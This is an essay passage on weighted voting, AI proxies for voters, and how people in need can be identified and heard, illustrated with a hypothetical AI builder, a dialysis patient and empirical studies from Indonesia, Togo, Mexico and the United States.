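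Guerrero is right that equal votes don't produce equal power, but his simplest scheme is a crude correction because it ranks people by power and ignores the size of the gaps between them. A billionaire may have many thousands of times a cook's influence, and a hundredfold difference in votes would not come close to balancing that. In a society where everyone had almost the same power, the same scheme would create a large inequality. He accepts that the size of the difference in votes should depend on how unequal a society is, so the scheme has to measure power, not just rank people by it. The builder's power over her AI system does not come from elections, so extra votes for other people can offset it only if she has to obey the result.

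Guerrero's instrumental argument is that politicians would have to compete for the support of the least powerful, who usually need the most from the state. A politician who now courts rich donors would instead try to find out why a local clinic has a waiting list. Since an extra pound or nurse generally does more good where people have less, he expects better results by both utilitarian and prioritarian standards. This seems plausible, though it depends on how well the least powerful can tell who has helped them.

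He also argues that people behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their place in society, would prefer power inversion, because those at the top can buy most of what they need and those at the bottom rely on politics for it. If society turned out to be equal, properly calibrated votes would be nearly equal too, so people would have lost nothing by choosing it. But the people behind this veil choose only between two ways of voting. Someone who feared being the patient might prefer a firm guarantee of treatment to a hundred votes, and the argument gives her no reason to want the votes once she has that guarantee.

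Guerrero's scheme gives more votes to people with less power, who often, but not always, have greater need. A famous actor with failing kidneys would have very few votes, even on the dialysis budget, while a healthy hermit would have close to a hundred. In the three-person case, the result depends on the size of the society. If the builder, the teacher and the patient belong to the top, middle and bottom power groups of a large society, the patient's option, Y, wins by 100 votes to 51. If the three make up the whole society and have one, two and three votes, the vote is tied.

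### Who sets the weights?

Both proposals need somebody to decide how many votes each person gets. Hayden, in *The False Promise of One Person, One Vote*, suggests that people settle on equal votes largely because they have given up on comparing how much different voters care. But giving everyone equal votes still amounts to estimating that their stakes are equal, which is a bad estimate in the patient's case.

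Even rough estimates of voters' stakes can produce much better decisions than equal votes. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) imagine a city voting on whether to allow taller buildings with cheaper flats. One resident in ten is a renter at risk of losing her home, who would gain 100 units if the proposal passed. The rest own homes and would each gain one unit if it failed. With equal votes the proposal loses by nine to one, although passing it would do more than ten times as much good as rejecting it. For every hundred residents, weighting votes accurately by stake gives the renters 1,000 votes and the owners 90. If officials estimate a renter's stake at only ten times an owner's, the renters still win by 100 to 90.

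Flanigan and her co-authors also prove more generally that, if there are five options and the weights are accurate, the option with the most weighted first choices always provides at least a fifth of the greatest total wellbeing available. Without any information about stakes, no rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee any fixed fraction. If the weights exaggerate some people's stakes by up to a factor of two, the guarantee falls to a tenth. These are worst cases, and the usual result should be better.

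The patient has less room for error than the renters. Her correct weight is 3 and she needs more than 2, so she would lose the vote if an official estimated it at 1.9. If the builder's own AI system made the estimate, the builder could decide the matter without casting a vote. The danger is greatest when the measurer assigns someone a stake of zero, because, as Farzulla points out, that person is then excluded from the decision.

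Angell and Huseby add that the weights depend on a theory of justice that the voters had no part in choosing. Even a convinced prioritarian might want a say in whether society adopts prioritarianism. The three could choose f by an equal vote, but if the builder and the teacher already knew that Y and Z were coming, they would pick an f that let Z win. It would be fairer to choose the weights before anyone can tell which decisions they will affect.

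People would also have reasons to exaggerate before the weights are set. The builder could claim that a small levy would ruin her, or the patient could overstate her symptoms. Officials could rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as a diagnosis of kidney failure. Once the weights are fixed, Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe, voters gain nothing by voting insincerely between two options. Under Guerrero's scheme, few people would turn down a salary to gain a few dozen votes out of billions, but hiding assets would cost them less. A briber who now buys one vote from a poor person would also get a hundred for the same money.

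Flanigan and colleagues suggest letting people reveal their stakes by what they give up. Each voter gets the same budget of voting power and divides it among several issues, but the squares of her weights may not add up to more than 1. Under simple assumptions about how voters reason, each voter weights the issues in proportion to her stakes in them. Suppose the ballot covers dialysis and road repairs, and the patient has three times as much at stake in dialysis as in roads, while the reverse is true for the other two voters. She then puts a weight of about 0.95 on dialysis and the other two put 0.32 each, so she outvotes them on that issue.

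The method fails people who need many things at once. Suppose the ballot also covers her housing, food and transport, and that everyone's stake in each is the same as their stake in dialysis, large for her and small for the others. Her budget now lets her put about 0.49 on each of the four issues, the builder and the teacher each put 0.28 on every issue, and she loses all four votes by 0.49 to 0.55. Flanigan and colleagues recognise that equal budgets undercount people with more at stake overall, and they recommend choosing the issues so that everyone has a lot at stake in at least one. That won't help someone who has a lot at stake in most of them. Making people buy votes with money would be worse, because a poor person gives up more when she spends a pound and so would buy fewer votes than her stake warrants.

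### Mistakes by voters with extra weight

Extra votes magnify the mistakes of the people who have them. Angell and Huseby imagine a disadvantaged voter with a mistaken idea of justice who helps to elect a candidate who shares it. Her policies make him worse off, so he gets even more votes and uses them to re-elect her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that good public discussion can correct many mistakes about facts, and that voters who care about the common good will mostly support the better option.

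The second claim is optimistic, but the risk of error is a weak objection in the patient's case. Suppose she finds the proposals so confusing that she votes for the wrong one a third of the time. With three votes, she gets dialysis two times out of three. With one vote, she never gets it, because the other two always vote for Z. Her mistakes would matter more if the others sometimes voted for the option that is good for her, or if one option was far worse for everybody.

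Guerrero defends less educated voters by arguing that they don't need to know economics to notice whether their housing or health care has improved. He adds that well-informed citizens tend to be more partisan and more inclined to reason towards what they already believe, and that politicians would have a new reason to explain themselves to people they now ignore. His first point is the strongest, since people in need often know firsthand how a service fails them. It applies less well to an AI system's objective, whose effects may take years to appear and may be hard to trace to any one decision.

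### Unequal votes and equal status

Estlund notes that Rawls called plural voting "perhaps the most obvious political inequality". Relational egalitarians such as Anderson and Kolodny also object to unequal votes, because they would stop people from relating to one another as equals. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, requires that people be able to see that their society treats them as equals. But giving the patient three votes and the builder one looks like favouritism to anyone who doubts the measurements behind those numbers.

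Guerrero replies that power inversion insults nobody, because it does not imply that anyone deserves to rule. If the builder lost her money and influence, her vote would grow like anyone else's. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* likewise argues that people can relate as moral and social equals with unequal votes, and that relational equality sometimes makes unequal votes more just. The reply is convincing against the charge that extra votes for the poor resemble extra votes for the educated, since the case for the latter rested on a claim that some people judge better than others. It does less to meet Christiano's requirement, because the builder may accept that votes should match stakes and still be unable to check that they do.

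Weighted votes can also stigmatise the people who hold them. Neighbours can tell that someone with a vote of strength 97 is near the bottom of society, and that someone with three votes on the dialysis budget is ill. The authorities could keep the weights secret, but that would make it even harder for anyone to see that these people were being treated fairly. A simple public rule for a whole group, such as a double vote on the clinic's budget for everyone who uses the clinic, would reveal less about each person and be easier to check, though it would fit individual stakes less closely.

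Another way to give affected people more influence is to reserve extra places for them, while each person still has one vote. Flanigan and colleagues mention a deliberative poll in Australia, in which a sample of citizens discussed reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. The organisers gave Indigenous people more places in some of the discussion groups than their share of the population would warrant. A board overseeing the builder's system could reserve extra seats for patients in the same way.

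### If an AI system could predict the votes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone could measure people's stakes precisely and still need a vote to find the best decision, because stakes show "the intensity but not the direction" of people's interests. A stranger can tell that the choice between dialysis at home and dialysis at a clinic matters a great deal to a patient, but somebody has to ask her which she prefers.

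The answer works well in that case and poorly in the case of Y and Z. Calculating the patient's three votes requires knowing that her score is 5 under Y and 2 under Z, and those numbers already show which option is better for her. The theorem guarantees the prioritarian's choice only if the weights are exact, and anyone who has exact weights will usually also know which option is better for each person. Votes add information mainly when the weights are rough, as with the city's renters, but then the guarantee is only approximate.

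AI could predict which way each person would vote, even where the weights are rough. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes personal agents that learn a citizen's preferences and habits and could vote on her behalf. If such agents could predict every choice without error, the builder's system could combine the predictions with the weights and carry out the result without anyone voting. The outcome would be exactly the one the weighted vote would have produced, so the reply from direction fails as an argument about results.

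People might still have reasons to vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that democracy also serves people's interests in running their own lives and in having others recognise them as moral agents. Correctly predicting that the patient would consent is not the same as getting her consent, just as knowing what she would order in a restaurant is not the same as letting her order. But the builder has these interests as much as the patient does, which supports giving each of them one vote rather than giving the patient three. Only the interest in running one's own life still favours extra votes for her, because more of her life depends on the decision.

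AI predictions can be wrong, and people may have reasons to mislead the AI, which restores some of the practical case for voting. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how people might choose what to reveal to an AI proxy to sway the group's decision. An agent that learns from what the patient tells it may therefore learn what she wants others to believe. A ballot would at least let her correct a prediction she disagreed with.

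Predicted votes could also make things worse for people with high stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that abstention can partly substitute for weighting votes by stakes. Suppose 40 per cent of voters have a lot at stake and all of them vote, while the other 60 per cent have little at stake and more than a third of them stay at home. The minority wins, as it should if votes were weighted by stakes. If AI agents vote for those who stay at home and every ballot counts equally, the majority wins by 60 to 40. But sick and poor people may be the ones who stay at home, and then the agents would help them.

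The voting method also matters. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports a study in which AI estimated the choices of people who abstained. Inaccurate estimates did not significantly change the results under the fairer voting methods it examined, and these methods resisted AI biases better than standard majority voting did. This is encouraging for collective results, but a patient whose agent misjudged her would still have had her vote cast the wrong way.

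A sensible arrangement would let the agent fill in a ballot that the patient could change until the vote closed. This would spare her most of the effort on days when she was too ill to read the proposals. She would also keep the power to vote for something the system had not predicted, or even something bad for her.

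## Who can tell what people in need require

An AI agent has to know what the patient wants before it can fill in her ballot, and somebody has to find out what she requires before the builder can help her. An old argument for giving people in need a vote is that outsiders get this wrong. John Stuart Mill made it in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), when most British workers could not vote. He complained that Parliament hardly ever tried to "look at any question with the eyes of a working man", though he did not accuse the classes in power of wanting to sacrifice the workers. For example, nearly all its leading men thought the employers were plainly right about strikes and the workers' view was absurd, and Mill thought that anyone who had studied the subject knew better.

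Applied to the AI system, the argument is that people in need know things about their situation that the people in charge don't, that help won't meet their needs without this knowledge, and that the people in charge will get it only by sharing control. Mill himself wanted educated people to have extra votes, so he evidently didn't think workers knew best about everything.

### What people in need know

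Standpoint theorists, many of them feminist philosophers and sociologists, explain why people with little power may see what others miss. In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins describes Black American women who worked as servants in white households. They saw their employers' families up close, while the employers had little reason to learn about the servants' lives. Similarly, the patient may know that she can't get to an early appointment because the first bus arrives too late, which her medical records don't show.

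Most standpoint theorists add that people who are poor or ill do not gain such knowledge automatically but work it out, often by comparing their experiences. Patients may each blame themselves for a missed appointment until they talk to one another and discover that they all depend on the same bus. This is a good reason to let patients meet rather than send each a questionnaire.

The patient may be a poor judge of other things she needs. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues that nobody feels a need directly. People feel signs of needs, such as thirst or pain, from which they or somebody else must infer the need. Someone whose medicine causes thirst may not need a drink. Someone with a sore knee may know that something is wrong without knowing whether she needs a painkiller, an operation or exercise. A patient may first learn from a doctor that she needs dialysis, which is one of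 McLeod's own examples.

McLeod accepts that people are normally the best authorities on their everyday needs, such as the need for a drink. A doctor's diagnosis also often starts from the symptoms a patient reports, so her account is important evidence about her condition. But a doctor can use that evidence without giving her a say in the decision. Its importance is therefore a stronger reason to ask her about her symptoms than to let her choose the AI system's objective.

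Other people may also see a need that the person affected cannot report. A young child in a violent home may be unable to tell anyone what is happening. *Better Together* (2025) describes a field experiment in which some child-protection workers could see an algorithm's risk assessment when deciding which reports to investigate. The assessments helped them direct investigations to children in need. The useful knowledge came from records and the workers' own judgement.

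### People who adapt to deprivation

People can also get used to going without. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen discusses a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen saw no reason to believe that the widows were so much healthier, and thought they had learned to expect little. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances.

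This is a problem for anyone who asks people what they need, and voting does not avoid it. A widow who tells a surveyor that she is well may also vote against spending money on widows' health. An AI system that predicted her preferences perfectly would learn to give her very little. Gough, writing about climate change, argues that a measure of wellbeing fit for the whole world and for future generations must rest on human need, and he criticises measures based on satisfied preferences.

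The philosopher Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against concluding that deprived people cannot judge their own good. Many who seem to accept deprivation are making the best of bad options, and would choose differently if they had better ones. She recommends working out with them what would improve their lives. This seems the right approach if the patient says she doesn't mind missing a dialysis session. She may have lost hope or be unable to pay for the taxi, and offering her the taxi would help show which. A builder who assumed that her preferences were adaptive could dismiss anything she said.

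### Deciding what counts as a need

The philosopher Nancy Fraser thinks that the power to say what someone needs is political. In *Struggle over Needs* (1989), she observes that almost everyone agrees homeless people need shelter from the cold, but they disagree about whether that means permission to sleep beside a hot-air vent, a bed in a temporary hostel or a permanent home. People who answer such questions for others often present their answer as a technical matter.

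Her example is the shelters that American feminists set up in the 1970s for women with violent husbands. At first the women who stayed helped one another and came to see the violence as a political problem. Once local governments began to pay for the shelters, professional social workers arrived who tended to treat the women as clients in need of therapy. The women still had a safe place to sleep, but other people had redefined their problem.

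In *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983), the émigré Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus made a broader charge. They argued that in Soviet-type societies, the officials who decided what the economy would produce also decided which needs counted, and citizens had neither free elections nor a proper market through which to insist on other needs. The charge would apply to the builder if her system came to provide most goods and services. If its objective included the need for dialysis but not for company during the long sessions, the patient might have nowhere else to find company.

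In *Thinking about Human Need*, Len Doyal agrees that self-proclaimed authorities have long abused the idea of need to justify their power, especially where people believe that only experts can identify needs. But he rejects the conclusion that needs are whatever people in each culture say they are. Someone who prefers pluralism to dictatorship presumably thinks that people flourish under pluralism. Doyal argues that without some universal account of need, she can neither explain what flourishing means nor object when a culture seriously harms its own vulnerable members.

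Doyal and Gough (1991), in *A theory of human need*, argue that health and autonomy are universal and objective needs. They conclude that societies should combine state planning with political democracy, so that expert knowledge and the experience of the people concerned both shape what the state provides. Soper (1993), in a review also called *A Theory of Human Need*, points out that the more abstractly any such theory describes needs, the fewer people will dispute it, but the less it may help anyone decide which services to provide.

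Soper's difficulty, like Fraser's, is about how much pain, travel or boredom the patient should have to put up with when the money could help somebody else. Medical evidence can't settle that, although it can show which treatments would keep her alive, and nobody disputes that she needs to stay alive. Doyal is therefore right that there are facts about need, but they leave a good deal for someone to decide, as Fraser argues. The patient has a stronger case for a share in deciding how much hardship is acceptable than for a share in settling medical questions, such as whether her kidneys work.

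### Finding the poor by formula or by village meeting

Economists have tested whether local people identify poverty better than officials do. For *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods where the government was giving some households a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. In a randomly chosen third of the neighbourhoods, officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike. A formula predicted how much the household consumed from these facts. In another third, residents met and ranked every household by placing name cards along a string that ran from poorest to best off.

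The researchers had already surveyed a sample of households about their consumption. They counted an error whenever a method left out a poor household or included one that wasn't poor. The formula misclassified 30 per cent of households and the meetings 33 per cent. The formula left out 48 per cent of the very poorest households, and the meetings did about as well or slightly better. The researchers' simulations suggested that a typical aid programme would reduce poverty by about the same amount under either method.

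Residents clearly preferred the meetings, which led to 60 per cent fewer complaints. Meetings open only to local leaders produced no more errors than meetings open to everyone, and leaders' relatives were less likely than other households to receive the money, which suggests that leaders were not rewarding their friends. Tiredness may explain some of the errors, since the meetings lasted about an hour and forty minutes on average and seemed to become less accurate as they went on.

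The main explanation was that villagers had a different idea of poverty from the government's. When two households consumed the same amount per person, for instance, villagers ranked a widow's household as poorer, apparently because they took her ability to earn into account. The lists from their meetings also agreed better with how people rated their own poverty, with a correlation of about 0.45, compared with 0.34 for the formula (1 would be perfect agreement). So the formula was more accurate by the government's definition of poverty, but the meetings were more accurate by the residents' own, which illustrates Fraser's point.

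The experiment offers less support for the claim that the poor themselves must decide. On average 45 per cent of households attended a meeting, and a handful of teachers and religious leaders produced equally accurate lists on their own. Knowing the neighbours helped, and people who are not poor can know them well too.

A second Indonesian trial involved poor people more directly. In a later report, also titled *Targeting the poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues compared the formula with self-targeting, in which people who consider themselves poor apply. Self-targeting found poorer recipients and cost less to administer. A person's decision to apply is therefore useful evidence of her need, although the applicants did not help design the programme or set its rules.

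### Cash or goods

Once an aid programme has found people in need, it can give them goods or let them choose what to buy. Cunha (2014), in *Testing Paternalism*, studied a Mexican programme that randomly assigned poor villages to receive either boxes of food or cash. Compared with cash, the food led to slightly different diets for women and children but no meaningful difference in their health. There was hardly any sign that families given cash spent more of it on things other than food. On this evidence, the officials' knowledge of nutrition added little that the families needed.

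A trial in northern Ecuador gave more mixed results. *Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) compared three ways of giving households the same value of aid. All three improved what people ate, but food parcels raised calories the most and vouchers increased dietary variety the most. The best form of aid therefore depended on which aspect of diet mattered most. Families given cash could decide that for themselves, while parcels and vouchers left more of the choice to the people running the programme.

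These trials support the claim that poor people usually know how to use help, but they gave each household control only of its own share. No recipient voted on how much to give or to whom. Cash is also less useful when what a person needs is expensive, hard to judge or not for sale nearby. The patient could choose her own groceries with a modest grant, but she could not buy a dialysis machine, hire a nurse and check the water supply. For dialysis she depends on a service that other people design, and her knowledge can help only if it reaches them.

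### Predicting poverty from phone records

Machine learning can identify some people in need without asking them anything. In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency payments to poor people in the countryside, but it had no register of their incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government choose recipients, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They surveyed a sample of phone users about their living conditions and trained an algorithm to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The algorithm then estimated how poor other subscribers were.

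There was enough money for 29 per cent of people in the 100 poorest districts. The phone method left out 53 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent, fewer than the 59 to 78 per cent that the other methods available to the government would have left out. In a simulated national programme, the phone method left out 50 per cent of the poorest, against 37 per cent for a well-calibrated formula based on a household survey. People without access to a phone could not receive the payments. When the model or the phone records were about eighteen months old, the method lost nearly all the accuracy it had gained over choosing whole districts.

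More recently, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared phone data directly with local knowledge in southern Bangladesh, where an aid programme paid about $300 each to 22,000 households. Their phone algorithm, which used 1,578 statistics about each person's calls, texts, movements and data use, identified households with low consumption more accurately than neighbourhood meetings did. A formula based on household surveys was much more accurate than either. Because the phone method is so cheap, the researchers estimate that it would do the most good in up to 30 per cent of countries' aid programmes.

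This counts against the view that outsiders cannot identify the poor. However, the researchers again measured accuracy by consumption. As in Indonesia, the meetings favoured widows and widowers. Choosing a widow who consumes slightly too much counts as an error by that measure, but it is good judgement if widowhood is a hardship that consumption misses. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study from Afghanistan, warns that such centralised methods may reinforce existing power structures. It adds that some communities prefer to choose recipients themselves, while others consider that less legitimate.

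The builder could learn from phone records that the patient is probably poor, but not that she needs dialysis, let alone that she would rather have it at home.

### Predicting what people would say

Language models might fill that gap by predicting what people would say if asked. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. People do not always answer the same question the same way, so participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The model reproduced their answers 85 per cent as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later.

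The interviews also made the predictions fairer. When the model had only people's demographic details, its accuracy on the survey differed by about 12 percentage points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. With interviews, that gap fell to about 8 points, and the gap between racial groups fell from about 3 points to 2. So the model predicted people much better after somebody had listened to them, which supports part of Mill's argument, although the interviews gave nobody a vote.

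Predictions about whole groups can also go wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people with 16 demographic identities. When asked to speak as a member of a group, the models often answered as outsiders imagine a member would, and their answers varied less than real people's did. One reason is that online text rarely reveals who wrote it, so a model may learn about blindness mainly from sighted people.

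More data reduces such errors. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, trained models on how different groups had answered 3,362 survey questions. This cut the gap between the models' predictions and people's actual answers by up to 46 per cent, and also helped with groups not in the training data. But a system that learns from everyone together can still predict small groups badly. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues described earlier, a single reward model did worse than a coin toss at predicting the choices of a heavily outnumbered minority.

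Most of this research concerns opinions, usually Americans' opinions, and a system may predict a person's opinions well but her needs badly. Today's models are stronger than the ones in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes. Even so, no model can infer from a patient's age and income that the first bus arrives too late. If she tells her own AI agent about the bus, the agent could pass that on to the builder's system within seconds. AI therefore weakens the claim that people in charge cannot find out what the poor need, but only where poor people have some way of being heard.

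### Who helped to build a food allocation algorithm

One project tried to give people affected by an algorithm a real say in its decisions. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and sends it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the destinations by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations to build an algorithm that would recommend where each donation should go.

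Each participant chose which organisation should get the food in dozens of imaginary pairs, which differed in things such as distance and local poverty. Software learned a model of each person's priorities, and participants could also write their own scoring rules. For every donation, each model ranks all the eligible organisations. If there are m organisations, the top-ranked one gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. The algorithm adds up the points from all the models and shows the top twelve organisations to a member of staff, who makes the final decision.

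The participants also discussed how much each group's models should count, and on average gave 46 per cent of the weight to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. They favoured the staff because the staff knew most about the whole operation. Three staff members shared the 46 per cent and eight recipient organisations shared the 24 per cent, so one staff member's model counted about five times as much as one organisation's.

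The people who ate the food had no votes. The researchers said that these people generally didn't know how the charity worked, and that the charity didn't have their contact details, for privacy reasons. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. One of the eight organisations was an animal shelter, so a member of its staff had more say over the algorithm than a hungry family did. The researchers said they would look for ways to include clients later.

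The results were still good for poorer areas. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, *WeBuildAI* compared the algorithm's first choices with the staff's decisions. Under the algorithm, the less-favoured half of the organisations would have received about 20 per cent of the donations instead of 5 per cent. The typical donation would have gone to a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 21.6 per cent rather than 18.3 per cent, and the typical journey would have been slightly shorter.

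This does not show that participation caused the improvement. Part of the problem was that busy staff tended to remember organisations they had recently helped, and an algorithm written by the staff alone might have corrected that too. The project did correct some of the staff's beliefs, including the assumption that volunteers cared mostly about short journeys. The volunteers' models showed that many gave real weight to need, though a survey might have revealed this at less expense.

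*WeBuildAI* also illustrates a risk of basing the patient's control on her knowledge. When people divide power according to who knows most, they may give most of it to those who already run the system. The patient knows more than the builder about her own life but less about the system, and both kinds of knowledge affect whether the dialysis arrives.

### Being asked and having a share of control

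*RescueLens* (2025) describes a language model that sorts the feedback volunteers send to the same charity, 412 Food Rescue. A volunteer might report that a shop keeps missing its collections or that drivers cannot find an entrance, and the organisers can then telephone the shop or change the directions. Only a small fraction of volunteers leave feedback. Their comments can improve the service, but the organisers decide what to do about them.

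For problems of this kind, the argument from knowledge requires only information. If the patient's difficulty is a bus timetable, a builder who learns about it and wants to help can move the appointment. The same holds for her symptoms, her income and her preference for treatment at home. She must be able to raise matters nobody thought to ask about, but an open complaints line would allow that, and an AI system could read every message.

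Delgado, Yang and colleagues, in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, find it hard to tell how much influence different forms of participation give people. *Participatory AI* suggests checking whether the public's input could change a specific model, rule or deployment. Feedback can pass this check, since a patient's complaint may lead to a better service. But if the builder is free to ignore the complaint, the patient has influence only as long as the builder chooses to listen.

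Part of Alatas and colleagues' Indonesian experiment came close to testing the difference. In the remaining third of the neighbourhoods, residents ranked everyone as before, but they knew that officials would check the poorest households with the formula and make the final list. Residents thus supplied their knowledge without making the final decision. This combined method was about as inaccurate as the meetings. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 4, people rated the meetings about a quarter of a point higher than the formula, but they did not rate the combined method clearly higher than the formula.

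People may have been less satisfied because they valued the final say, or because they disagreed with the results, since the officials' check also moved the lists away from the residents' own idea of poverty. An experiment could separate these explanations by having officials copy the residents' ranking exactly while keeping the right to change it.

The patient may not tell the builder everything she knows unless she has some protection. If the builder can end her treatment, she may not dare to report that the nurses are careless. A vote could make her bolder, but so could an anonymous complaints line or a legal right to treatment that the builder cannot withdraw. The need for honest information is therefore a reason to protect her, and a share of control is only one way to do that.

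More information would not settle how much hardship is acceptable or how to weigh the patient's comfort against a new school. Even if the builder knew everyone's opinions, she would still have to choose between them. Fraser's argument gives the patient a claim to take part in that choice, though the teacher can make the same claim. Knowing what the patient needs also does not give the builder a motive to provide it. She may know exactly which sessions the patient will miss and why, and still decide that a later bus is not worth paying for.

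## Whether the powerful serve those who have no power

Nothing happens to the builder if she refuses to pay for the later bus. James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill, made this the central problem of his *Essay on Government* (1820). He thought people naturally want what others have, so anyone with unchecked power will use it to take from others. He concluded that a community is safe only if it can choose and dismiss its rulers, and if their terms are short enough that they must soon live under their own laws as ordinary citizens.

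The historian Thomas Macaulay replied in 1829 that rulers also want other things, such as the good opinion of the people around them. He was right, but the argument works with a weaker premise. Officials never have enough money or time for everyone, and even those who aren't greedy or cruel tend to give more of both to people who can reward or remove them and neglect everyone else.

A simplified version of the models economists use for elections illustrates this. A politician divides a budget among many people, and each person i benefits by the square root of the amount bᵢ that he or she receives. The politician cares about everyone's benefit equally, to a degree a, but she also wants votes, and vᵢ is the chance that person i casts a vote that counts. If she maximises

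(a + v₁)√b₁ + (a + v₂)√b₂ + …,

she gives each person an amount proportional to (a + vᵢ)². A politician who cares only about votes (a = 0) gives nothing to people who cannot vote. If she cares about welfare as much as votes (a = 1), a certain voter gets four times as much as a non-voter. Even if she cares four times as much about welfare, the voter still gets 56 per cent more.

Mill made a large exception to his argument. He thought a community could safely deny the vote to people whose interests were included in those of others. He put children and nearly all women in this group, because their fathers or husbands would vote on their behalf. Macaulay complained that Mill "placidly dogmatises away the interest of one half of the human race". Someone might similarly deny the patient a vote because her family and doctors have votes and wish her well.

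### Famines and elections

The best-known modern version of the argument is Amartya Sen's claim, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, separates two reasons that Sen gives. The first is that a free press reports hunger in remote districts, even when officials would rather hide it. The second is that democracy gives rulers an incentive to prevent famine. Famines kill millions of people, Sen writes, but "they don't kill the rulers", who suffer for them only if they face critics and can lose elections.

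Sen mainly contrasts India with China. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed about 30 million people, and the government kept up its disastrous policies for three years without having to answer to an opposition or a free press.

In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), Olivier Rubin disputes Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies. He examines food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar (1966), Malawi (2002) and Niger (2005), and argues that democratic politics sometimes made the response worse. Defenders of Sen can answer that these crises were too small to count as famines, or that the democracies were not functioning properly. Both answers may be reasonable in particular cases,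 but if a famine counts as evidence that a democracy was not functioning, no famine could ever refute the claim.

About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, although Ireland sent more than a hundred members to the British Parliament. Few Irish people could vote, and the Irish members were a minority in the House of Commons, so the government could fail most of Ireland and still keep its majority.

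Sen himself recognised a more serious limit. Indian voters and newspapers punished governments for sudden mass starvation, but seldom for steady undernourishment and poor health care. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in the 1980s, which were about 12 per thousand a year in India and 7 in China. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million additional deaths a year. About every eight years, India lost more people to its higher death rate than China had lost in the famine.

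Kidney failure resembles chronic deprivation more than famine. Patients die one at a time and in different towns, and each death has an ordinary medical explanation. Even if Sen is right about famine, elections may give a government little reason to notice that a clinic is turning people away.

### When more people's votes count

Women's suffrage in the United States offers a test of Mill's view that fathers and husbands would look after everyone's interests. States gave women the vote at different times, beginning with the territory of Wyoming in 1869, until a constitutional amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) found that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent when states changed their laws, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Public health spending rose suddenly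 and paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught hygiene, such as boiling milk and washing hands. The decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that hygiene helps to prevent.

Most fathers presumably loved their children and had been voting all along, but their votes had not produced the same campaigns. This is good evidence that well-meaning people can neglect a need when somebody else deals with it every day. But the children who survived benefited without having a vote, because people who cared for them gained one.

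The main weakness of the study is that women's organisations campaigned for hygiene as well as for the vote, so a strong women's movement might have saved children's lives even without suffrage. But Miller found no sign that deaths were already falling faster before the laws changed, and the effect was similar in states that had the women's vote imposed on them. One federal programme also suggests that politicians were thinking about votes. In 1921 Congress began to fund health care for mothers and infants, which the historian J. Stanley Lemons attributes largely to members' fear that women would vote as a bloc. Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, after it had become clear that women voted much as men did, although doctors had also lobbied against it.

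Black Americans in the South faced far more hostile politicians when they gained the vote. Several southern states used literacy tests to keep them off the electoral register until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) compared these states with southern states without them. Between 1964 and 1968, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 34 to 57 per cent in the states with tests, and from 60 to 71 per cent in the others. The governments of the states that had used tests then began to send more money to counties where more Black people lived. The average county in those states received 12.4 per cent more per person over the next decade and a half. A later version of the study puts the increase at 16.4 per cent, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015).

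Nearly three-quarters of these state transfers paid for education. The politicians who redirected them were almost all white, since the South had no Black governors and few Black legislators at the time. George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, had promised "segregation forever" in 1963, but by the 1970s he courted Black voters and crowned a Black homecoming queen at the state university. Black people's votes seem to have changed what these politicians did, whether or not the politicians became kinder.

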